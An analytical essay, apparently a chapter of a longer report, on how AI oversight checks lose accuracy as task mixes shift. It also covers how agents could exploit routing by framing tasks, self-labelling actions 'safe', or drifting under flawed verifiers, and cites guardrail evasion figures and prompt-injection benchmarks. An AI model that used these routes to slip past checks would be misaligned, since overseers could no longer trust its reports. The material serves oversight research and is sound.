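In the earlier category of routine file edits, oversight missed 80% of bad edits to deployment settings and 3% of other bad edits, which gave a miss rate of about 4.5%. Three changes could make that figure out of date:

1. A known subgroup grows. Agents that used to change mostly wording and layout now spend more of their time on settings.
2. A new kind of task enters the category. Staff start asking agents to edit the instruction files that other agents follow, and the router files these edits as routine because they look like any other text.
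3. The right answer for a familiar task changes. A setting that keeps customer records for 90 days was fine until a new rule required deletion after 30, and the judge still approves it.

These three changes correspond roughly to subgroup shift, unseen-data shift and concept shift in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the earlier formula for a category's miss rate, growth in a known subgroup changes the subgroups' shares of the bad outputs. A new kind of task adds a term that nobody has measured. A change in the correct answer alters which outputs count as bad, so it can affect both the subgroups' shares and their miss rates.

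Correct answers can change because a developer revises its own rules, as well as because of outside events. Anthropic loosened Claude Code's rule on pushes to a project's main branch between March and November 2026. Some approvals that were correct in November would count as misses against a test set labelled in March.

### From 4.5% to 18.4%

Suppose settings edits grow from 2% to 20% of the category, and bad edits remain equally common in both groups. The miss rate becomes:

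0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 3% = 16% + 2.4% = 18.4%

If 500 of 10,000 edits are bad, oversight now misses 92 of them instead of about 23, and 80 of the 92 are settings edits. Sohoni and colleagues showed that ordinary training can fail almost completely on a very rare subgroup, so growth may do the most damage when it occurs in the types of task with the fewest examples in the original test.

The office's dashboard may still show a miss rate of 4.5%. To calculate that rate, the office has to know which edits were bad, and new edits arrive unlabelled. It therefore runs the judge on a test set that people labelled when settings edits were 2% of the work. The judge and the test set haven't changed, so the result is the same every week. The live figures may even look better. If the judge never flags a good edit, it used to flag 477 edits in 10,000 and now flags 408, so the pass rate rises from 95.2%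 to 95.9%.

An office that had measured the two groups separately could count the new mix and work out the 18.4% without labelling anything. But a test set of 500 bad edits would contain only about ten settings edits. If oversight missed eight of those ten, that would be consistent with a true miss rate for settings edits anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and so with a new overall rate between 11% and 22%. Separate guarantees for each group are more robust to changes in the mix. If oversight misses at most 5% of the bad edits in every named group, the overall miss rate can't exceed 5% for any mix of those groups, provided the edits within each group stay the same.

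Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the effect of this kind of growth on a system that sorts requests by what the user wants. The system acts only when it is confident enough, and the researchers aimed for at least 90% of those decisions to be right. When requests outside the system's scope grew to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% were right. Reweighting the old data to match the exact new proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the system then acted on just 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it acted on 68.7% of requests and was right 86.7% of the time, short of the target.

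Small categories can also grow between training and testing. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the harm categories that each had less than 5% of the training prompts made up a combined 14.0% of training prompts but 38.6% of test prompts. After standard training, three models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the prompts in these categories and 16.5% of the others. At those rates, the change in mix alone would raise the overall rate of harmful responses from about 18% to 22%. These figures measure the models' own failures rather than mistakes by anyone checking them.

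### New breeds of an old class

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested what happens when a class keeps its name but its contents change. They grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader ones, then randomly assigned half the subclasses of each broad class to training and half to testing. In one task, the classifier learned "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and then had to recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

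| Task | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad classes | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 narrower classes | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 classes of living things | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 classes of non-living things | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points on new subclasses. Retraining only the classifier's last layer on these subclasses recovered between 58% and 81% of the loss, so the classifier had already learned many of the features it needed. People sorting the photographs into two groups lost very little accuracy on the new subclasses. On the same task, the best model was more accurate than people on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones.

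These classifiers are old, and the more accurate ones dropped less, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems. But recent safety classifiers have the same weakness. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a model that screens chatbot conversations, which the Chinese security company Sangfor put into service in March 2026. It scored between 77 and 94 out of 100 on six general safety benchmarks. When customers' traffic turned out to include requests for help with gambling, it caught only 42.6% of the harmful ones and blocked 17.8% of the harmless ones. After Sangfor added 2,740 machine-written gambling examples to the training data, a new version caught 98.9% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones. The model could learn the topic, but its scores on the general benchmarks had not revealed the gap.

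In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained guardrails on conversations from seven sources and tested them on two others. On the new sources, the accuracy of one guardrail, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%, but its F1 score for unsafe conversations fell from 91.3 to 36.9. F1 combines the share of unsafe conversations the guardrail caught with the share of its alarms that were right. It also depends on how common unsafe conversations are, so some of the fall may reflect the make-up of the new sources.

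Mo and colleagues also built a system in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guardrails, or to none. Its F1 score fell less on the new sources, from 91.5 to 66.3. The same specialists scored only 29.5 there with a simpler router based on similar past examples, so a router can evidently become outdated too. A single guardrail based on Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1, so the specialists had no clear advantage in telling safe from unsafe, but they were better at naming the kind of harm.

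A safety classifier can miss a much larger share of violations when it moves from conversations to agents. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Anyone who relied on the 15% figure to predict misses in AgentDojo would have expected about a third as many as there were. The classifier wrongly blocked about the same share of harmless cases in both tests.

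### Why the mix keeps moving

As AI systems gain abilities, people give them new kinds of work. Part of the rise in the success rate of OpenAI's research agents during 2026 may come from staff getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, which would mean that the mix of tasks changed too. Sangfor had to extend its guardrail to 15 new kinds of threat between April and June 2026. Some were familiar requests in new disguises, and others were new topics. Neither company's figures show how quickly the mix within a single category changes.

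Better models also produce different answers to the same questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked model judges to pick the better of two answers, one right and one wrong. On a set of maths problems, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, with little or no loss on the older ones. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. The subject also matters. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of models that score answers during training, cites one trained on maths that carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

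Longer tasks are harder to sort. Suppose 2% of an agent's steps need the sensitive criteria. If the steps are independent, a task with 50 steps has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. A request to "get the new branch office ready" might involve a seating plan, a change to payment details and a list of employees' medical needs. If the router sorts the whole task by its opening request, longer tasks alone can fill a routine category with work that doesn't belong there. Categories often overlap even in material that is easier to sort. Among the unsafe conversations that Mo and colleagues collected, 35% fell into more than one category of violation.

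Longer inputs can weaken a check even when the topic stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. The simplest kind averages its score over every token, or piece of text. Fifty suspicious tokens are 10% of a 500-token request but only 0.1% of a 50,000-token one, so averaging can hide them. The paper's new designs, some of which look for the highest-scoring token or passage, worked better on long inputs. Training on long inputs would have required over ten times the resources for similar results.

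### What the warning signs miss

An operator who can't label everything may watch for indirect signs of change, such as growth in the fallback category, more disagreement between judges, or a change in the inputs.

The fallback category grows when the router's confidence falls. If settings edits become ten times as common but the router still classifies them as file edits, none go to the fallback. The instruction files for other agents might go there if they look unusual, but the router in the example classified them with high confidence. A new rule on customer records doesn't affect the router, because the edits look the same as before.

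Disagreement between judges is a noisy signal. When Mo and colleagues had three models label 32,460 conversations, all three agreed on both safety and category for only 62% of them. If a new kind of task made up 2% of the work and the judges disagreed about every case, the share of disputed cases would rise only from 38% to about 39%. Judges may also make the same mistake. On one of Sangfor's new topics, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, all eight open guardrails in the comparison had F1 scores of 27 or lower, and four scored below 1. Some of them may never have been meant to enforce a Chinese company's policy on that subject, but if an operator had used them to enforce it, they would mostly have agreed with one another while letting the harmful material through.

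Changes in the inputs are the best sign that a known subgroup has grown. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and an overseer could use the same test. If the growth in settings edits were the only difference, the classifier's ROC AUC could be at most 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That difference is detectable over thousands of edits, but it looks small and doesn't indicate that the miss rate has quadrupled.

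New topics in ordinary wording are harder to detect. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when a detector finds unusual inputs. The detector was never triggered on two of the three new topics. Sangfor's own system looks for inputs whose meaning is far from anything in its training data and alerts staff once at least 30 of them form a cluster. The staff then decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. Even so, Sangfor has found most such gaps through its customers.

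| Change | Fallback growth misses it if | Judge disagreement misses it if | Input monitoring misses it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known subgroup grows | the router places the tasks confidently | the judges make the same mistakes | the monitor doesn't record what sets the subgroup apart |
| A new kind of task arrives | the tasks resemble familiar ones | the judges share a blind spot | the wording is ordinary or the tasks are few |
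| The right answer changes | always, if the inputs stay the same | all the judges still use the old answer | always, if the inputs stay the same |

To detect a changed answer, someone usually has to label recent work by the new standard. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of their system's confident, correct decisions into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. When 2.5% of those decisions changed, their monitor, which labelled 5% of the traffic, detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. So few added errors are hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample. When 5% changed, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system then acted on only about half of the requests. At 10%, the system could not meet the target in any run and stopped acting.

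## When someone gains from how a task is described

The mix of tasks can change without anyone trying to avoid a check. But the people and agents who submit work often describe it too, so a router that relies on their descriptions gives them some control over which criteria apply. The way someone describes a task, called task framing, can change its category without changing the request.

In the office example, the sensitive criteria miss 5% of bad outputs and the routine criteria miss 90%. Someone trying to divert a payment could therefore raise the chance of success from 5% to 90% by getting the task into the routine queue. An honest employee in a hurry may also call a payment change a contact update to avoid the slower queue. Most such changes will be correct, but the faulty ones will get the weaker check.

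A few such descriptions can raise the miss rate substantially. Oversight in the office originally missed 4.2 of the 50 bad outputs, or 8.4%. Suppose 10 of the 50 now come with descriptions that the router sends to "routine" 80% of the time. Those 10 produce 10 × (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 7.3 misses and the other 40 produce about 3.4, so the miss rate rises to about 21%.

### How a new category changes the verdict

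Economists have studied a similar problem in advertising. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, model an audience that groups similar situations and interprets a message in the same way throughout the group. The model has four steps:

1. The audience has to judge the quality of something, such as a shampoo.
2. It groups this situation with one other, whichever seems most likely from the information it has.
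3. It averages what the information implies in the two situations.
4. A persuader who knows this pays for a message if the message raises the estimate by more than it costs.

The average in the third step is:

estimate = p₀ × E₀ + p₁ × E₁

E₀ is the quality that the information implies in the actual situation, and E₁ is the quality it would imply in the other one. The weights p₀ and p₁ are the two situations' shares of the category.

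A persuader can exploit this by borrowing a message that means something in the other situation. For example, a shampoo maker advertised that it put silk in the bottle, although its own spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. A persuader can also change the category itself. The car rental company Avis told customers that it was number two and tried harder, which led them to see its smaller size as the mark of an underdog rather than a sign of failure.

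Changing the category is the closer match to task framing. Suppose a reviewer rates how safe it is to approve a request, from 0 to 100, and a change to a supplier's bank details deserves 50 regardless of wording. One wording makes the reviewer think of payments, which deserve 40 and make up 80% of that category, so the rating is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. Another wording suggests contact-sheet edits, which deserve 95 and make up 95% of their category, so the rating is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 95, or about 93. The second wording raises the rating by about 51 points without giving the reviewer any more information. The gain is largest when the task is rare in its new category, because the evidence about the task itself then counts for little. A pipeline that applies only the routine criteria gives that evidence no weight at all.

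The model also predicts that persuaders will sometimes hold back good news. Mutual funds tend not to advertise favourable returns when the market is falling, perhaps because any mention of returns makes investors think of chasing opportunities, which has little appeal at such times. An office agent could face the same incentive. If the words "confirmed with accounts" send a task to the sensitive queue, the agent can get faster approval by leaving them out, even though a reviewer would want to know about the confirmation.

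Suspicion alone doesn't protect the audience. In the main version of the model, people who understand the persuader's strategy react just as strongly as people who take every message at face value, because the reaction comes from the other situation in the category, where the message is honest. In a later model, from *Rational attitude change by reference cues*, buyers who know they think coarsely can pay to examine the product more closely. The equivalent in a pipeline would be to read the work itself when its description seems too convenient.

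### Features that are expensive to fake

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, ask how a classifier should allow for people who adapt to it. They set up a game between a Jury and a Contestant:

1. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.
2. The Contestant, whose true features are x, may present different features y at a cost of c(x, y).
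3. The Jury classifies y, but its verdict counts as correct only if it is right for x.

The Contestant chooses y to maximise:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant facing rejection changes features only if the cheapest accepted version costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues describe a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. Once the school uses this for admissions, parents can buy books. Suppose each extra book costs 0.05 and the school wants pupils whose homes originally had at least 100. With a threshold of 100, any family with more than 60 books buys the rest. With a threshold of 139, a family with 100 books buys 39 more for 1.95, while a family with 99 would have to pay 2.00 and doesn't buy them. The school now admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but families with 100 to 138 books have to buy some they don't need.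 *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses this "social burden", the least effort that a qualified person must make to be accepted. In an office, it might be the extra proof that honest staff have to attach to every request.

The higher threshold works only because faking has a known cost. If books were free, every family could reach any threshold, and the school would learn nothing from the number of books. When a classifier uses several features and the costs of changing them add up, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its cost.

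Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily add words but would be reluctant to remove a link or phone number, because the message would lose its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even with little gaming and with errors in the assumed difficulty of each change. But they chose the difficulty values by hand and simulated the gaming, so real spammers might have responded differently.

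The method also needs fairly simple costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that the basic version seems unrealistic because it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. The paper also allows people to want different outcomes. Most staff may prefer the routine queue, while someone who wants a careful second opinion describes a trivial task as sensitive. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers the weaker goal of finding a locally optimal classifier.

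Keeping the routing rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that such information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. An agent that submits thousands of tasks has many decisions to learn from.

### Labels from the party under review

A label is easier to change than most other features. Mullainathan and colleagues describe inexpensive American wines sold as "California Burgundy", which contain none of the pinot noir grape used in red Burgundy. In May 2007 shops charged an average of $12.60 for a five-litre package of one producer's California Burgundy and $11.87 for the same producer's "Delicious Red". The more expensive wine may have been better for some other reason, but buyers could not judge its quality from the name alone.

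Agents and software tools can label their own work in the same way. An agent may state that a command is safe, or a tool may declare that it only reads files. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are dangerous, and the agent labels 95% of the harmless actions and 20% of the dangerous ones "safe". Only about 1.1% of the labelled actions are dangerous, so an operator might skip the check on them. That lets through a fifth of the dangerous actions. If the agent later learns that the label avoids a check and puts it on every dangerous action, all of them get through. About 5.2% of the labelled actions are then dangerous, slightly more than the 5% among all the agent's actions.

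Designers therefore have good reason to discount such labels, and Claude Code's auto mode removes the agent's own explanations before its classifier judges an action. This loses some honest information. Designers can keep part of it by letting a label make the check stricter but never more lenient, since an agent seldom gains by falsely calling its own action dangerous. An operator can also enforce a claim rather than trust it. For example, if a tool is described as read-only, the operator can run it without permission to write files.

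### Two wordings of one request

Another approach is to judge the output, so that the description matters less. OpenAI moved in this direction with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) begins with two requests to o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical information about fireworks. The information is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, o3 had put too much weight on the user's apparent intent. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

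OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety policies. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains, the company adds the relevant policy to each training prompt and records the model's reasoning and answer. It then removes the policy and trains the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, the company uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policy.

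The policy text depends on the prompt's safety category. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, assigns each request to one or more of eight categories and pairs it with the policy for each. A single policy covering every category would avoid the sorting, but it would be long. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that a model given comprehensive policies in its prompt may respond slowly or miss the instruction that applies. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses separate policies because the full text may impair some open models' reasoning. To keep its rules simple, it has the model refuse every request in a hazardous category outright, without the sympathy that OpenAI's earlier design required for messages about self-harm.

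Safe-completion training keeps the category policies but changes what earns a reward. Refusal training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy and somewhere in between for a minor one. Helpfulness can come from answering the request or from offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal. With invented scores, three answers to the same dual-use request might earn:

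| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance without those details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied together, helpfulness cannot make up for a severe breach, though it might in the weighted sum that rule-based rewards use. GPT-5, given the same neutrally worded request that o3 had answered in full, withheld the operational details and suggested published standards and manufacturers' data.

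To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained one model with refusals and another with safe-completions, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each from every model, and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

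In the controlled pair, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On a scale of 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe answers in the controlled pair rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of that larger gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2.

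Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

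GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often rewording a request changes the answer, so the gains on dual-use prompts are only indirect evidence that framing matters less. Some framing still matters by design, because the revised policy on illicit behaviour calls for a refusal when a user openly states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

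Misrouting also remains possible, because the safety score measures compliance with the policy for the prompt's category. If a prompt is in the wrong category, a harmful answer may comply with that category's policy and score 1 for safety. If the answer is also fully helpful, it gets the highest possible reward. The automatic safety grader in the experiments also uses the category's policy, so it could make the same mistake. Another grader rates the severity of harm without using the policy, but the reported severity results cover only answers that the safety grader had marked unsafe. The human reviewers are therefore the best check on misrouting, at least for illicit behaviour.

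### The same pressure without a motive

Even if nobody is trying to get past a check, training can make bad answers more common when the check's fixed criteria accept them, because they earn the same reward as good ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in reinforcement learning with an automatic check. They assume that the check never changes and that its only errors are accepting wrong answers.

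Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p × (1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls at the same time if:

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

The left side is the loss of correct answers as wrong ones make up a larger share of those accepted, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. For example, if p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the average reward rises by a third but correct answers fall from 48% to 40%.

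Two factors determine whether q grows. First, training reinforces wrong answers that pass in proportion to their share of accepted answers, other things being equal. Second, changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely relative to correct answers. In one set of simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

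Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong at the beginning and right at the end, so the model could pass by copying it. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately started the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were errors of this kind, so the result shows a possible degree of drift rather than a typical one.

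No one could have detected the problem from the training record alone. Suppose that in one case every accepted answer is right and in another some are wrong, but the check gives the same verdicts in both. Training then leaves the same record, so an alarm based only on that record goes off equally often in both cases. More data from the same check doesn't help, so someone has to supply other information about which answers are correct.

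A category's criteria can create the same pressure wherever bad work can pass them, including on misrouted and atypical tasks. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar drift in models trained to win human approval. If the model also writes the task descriptions used for routing, training would probably favour wordings that lead to more lenient criteria, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

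Moya and colleagues largely prevented the drift by auditing accepted answers during training. They used the audits to make wrong answers less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. The model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The audits were always correct, which is easy to achieve when the task is to replace digits but much harder when it is to summarise a health survey without exposing anyone.

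## Finding the groups that categories hide

Random audits are less useful when bad work is rare, as it is among routine file edits, so it helps to know where to look. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding weak subgroups in their X-ray datasets: labelling subgroups chosen in advance, reading through a model's errors for patterns, and clustering the cases with an algorithm to see which clusters have high error rates.

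### Labels, errors and clusters

Labelling in advance requires a list of subgroups, a test set with known right answers and someone qualified to assign each case to a subgroup. The evaluator then calculates the error rate for each subgroup. Only the test set needs these labels, so this takes much less work than relabelling the training data. Evaluators used a radiologist's labels in this way to find the model's weakness on subtle hip fractures. In the office, someone would list "deployment settings", "wording" and "layout" as subgroups and tag a few thousand edits.

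This method's weakness is that it measures error rates only for the subgroups that the list's author thought of, and nobody has time to label every conceivable one. Lists also go out of date. New treatments leave new marks on X-rays, and last year's list of file edits would have no entry for the instruction files that agents now follow.

Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes, so the auditor doesn't need a list of groups. The radiologist noticed the missing chest drains this way. To measure the gap, the radiologist labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had a drain. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if it didn't.

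An auditor has to recognise a pattern in the errors, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one. The radiologist also had a test set with correct answers, which a live pipeline lacks.

When there are many known errors, a model can read them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran agents in 347 generated environments and turned 1,244 explained failures into 536 descriptions. One describes an agent that transfers a customer to a person and then skips the required closing steps. Each description covers little more than two failures on average, so many are leads to follow up rather than measured weaknesses. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) checked 800 research runs for predefined patterns and found overclaiming in 78.1% of the runs. This is useful to know about the agents, but a fault found in most runs doesn't point to a small group.

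Clustering leaves the grouping to an algorithm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which places k centre points among the cases, assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases and repeats until the groups settle. Their procedure was:

1. Take all the test images in one class, such as collapsed lungs, and represent each by the numbers the model computes just before its final answer.
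2. Run k-means with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each k, consider only clusters of more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of these pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

A person then compares the two clusters. For collapsed lungs, 84% of images in the low-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. A radiologist would soon notice this difference.

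The procedure failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, and degenerative joint disease in 12% and 8%. These differences were too small for anyone comparing the clusters to have suspected either subgroup, although the model was excellent on one and poor on the other. The algorithm can separate groups only if they differ in the chosen numbers. The minimum cluster size also rules out small groups, so the 38 subtle hip fractures could never have formed a qualifying cluster of their own.

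### Where two checks disagree

All three methods need to know which answers were wrong. Anthropic found a partial way round this by comparing two imperfect judgements of the same conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
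2. Another model converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and k-means groups similar conversations, often into thousands of clusters.
3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. They can colour it by language, for example, or by how often a safety classifier flagged the conversations.

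Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at the time. In a test on 19,476 machine-written conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% under the right one of 20 broad headings. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, and the researchers believe this was partly because Claude was evasive about the material. To protect privacy in general research, Clio discards clusters with too few users or conversations. Safety investigators keep the small clusters and can trace them to accounts.

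To look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. A high concern score with a low flag rate suggests that the classifiers missed concerning conversations, while a low score with a high flag rate suggests false alarms.

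The possible misses included translations of sexually explicit material, which the classifiers often failed to flag. These translations were a hidden subgroup of sexual content, a category the classifiers already covered. The classifiers also flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused others.

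The false alarms included requests for help with CVs, possibly because personal details in a CV resemble the material in attempts to track someone. Security-related programming questions, advice on profile pictures, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters also caused false alarms.

This comparison used the model's concern score as the ground truth. Tamkin and colleagues had checked that score against human scores on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's automated safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations, and most of the rest, drawn at random, were probably harmless. The check therefore had little chance of including the most worrying cases, those in clusters that don't stand out because both the classifiers and the model rate them as harmless.

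A cluster's average can hide a subgroup, just as a category's can. If 2% of the conversations in a cluster deserve a 5 and the rest a 1, the average is 1.08, which is too low for the published chart because it omits clusters below 1.75.

Clio also found abuse by many accounts that were working together. They had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, but no individual request broke the rules, so checking conversations one at a time could not have caught them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for harms it had not anticipated, both after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections.

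Since then, Anthropic has also used the system to study ordinary use. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched conversations to the tasks that make up different occupations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the system is now called Anthropic Insights, and groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR have each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. When a study turns up violations, Anthropic sends the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz report in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that several other providers have similar systems. They also extracted private medical details from a local copy of Clio by planting chats in its data.

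The outside studies showed that such a system can easily create misleading groups. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) therefore recommends a "nothing notable" option. It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics although each goes into only one cluster. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

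### Newer searches

Slice finding is the usual name for automatically searching for groups on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier methods mostly dealt with image classification. Several newer methods work on language models and agents.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to name the skill that each benchmark question tests, then applies k-means repeatedly to divide the skills into a tree. A statistical test at each branch checks whether accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If a broad branch fails only because of one part, the search moves down to that part. On a maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that needed trigonometry. The researchers also planted ten known weaknesses in artificial results, and at most list lengths their method recovered them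 better than two older methods did at their best.

EvalTree also exposed a fault in the judging on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On a branch about sensitive and ethical communication, small, old models ranked well above GPT-4. Many requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. An overseer who finds a group of tasks on which a model scores poorly should therefore check the judging before concluding that the model is weak.

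In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) screen out groups that look weak only by chance. They fix a list of yes-or-no properties and measure the gap in error rates for each on one part of the data. They then shuffle the properties' labels to see how large a gap chance can produce. A property that passes this test must also show a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the rest of the data.

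In a test of 160 questions about linked tables, the model got 65% wrong when the answer took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. The procedure confirmed this gap, but it confirmed no gaps in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. That is weak evidence that the model performed evenly there, because in simulations with samples of these sizes, the procedure confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a gap had to be about 36 to 47 points. A standard statistical correction found the same patterns and produced fewer false reports.

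Once an operator suspects that a group exists, finding its other members can take fairly few labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which online comments to label, mostly those it was least sure about. For comments that readers said they disagreed with, it identified membership with 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Groups such as comments about women or Christians were easier to identify because their members share vocabulary. But the dataset already defined all these groups, so the experiment tested how well the algorithm could find members of a known group, not the harder job of thinking of the group in the first place.

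*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares the actions of different agents, or of one agent on different benchmarks, and requires neither a list of groups nor known errors. A model summarises each action in general terms. The system then plots the summaries on a map and directs a person to areas where one set of actions is dense and the others are sparse.

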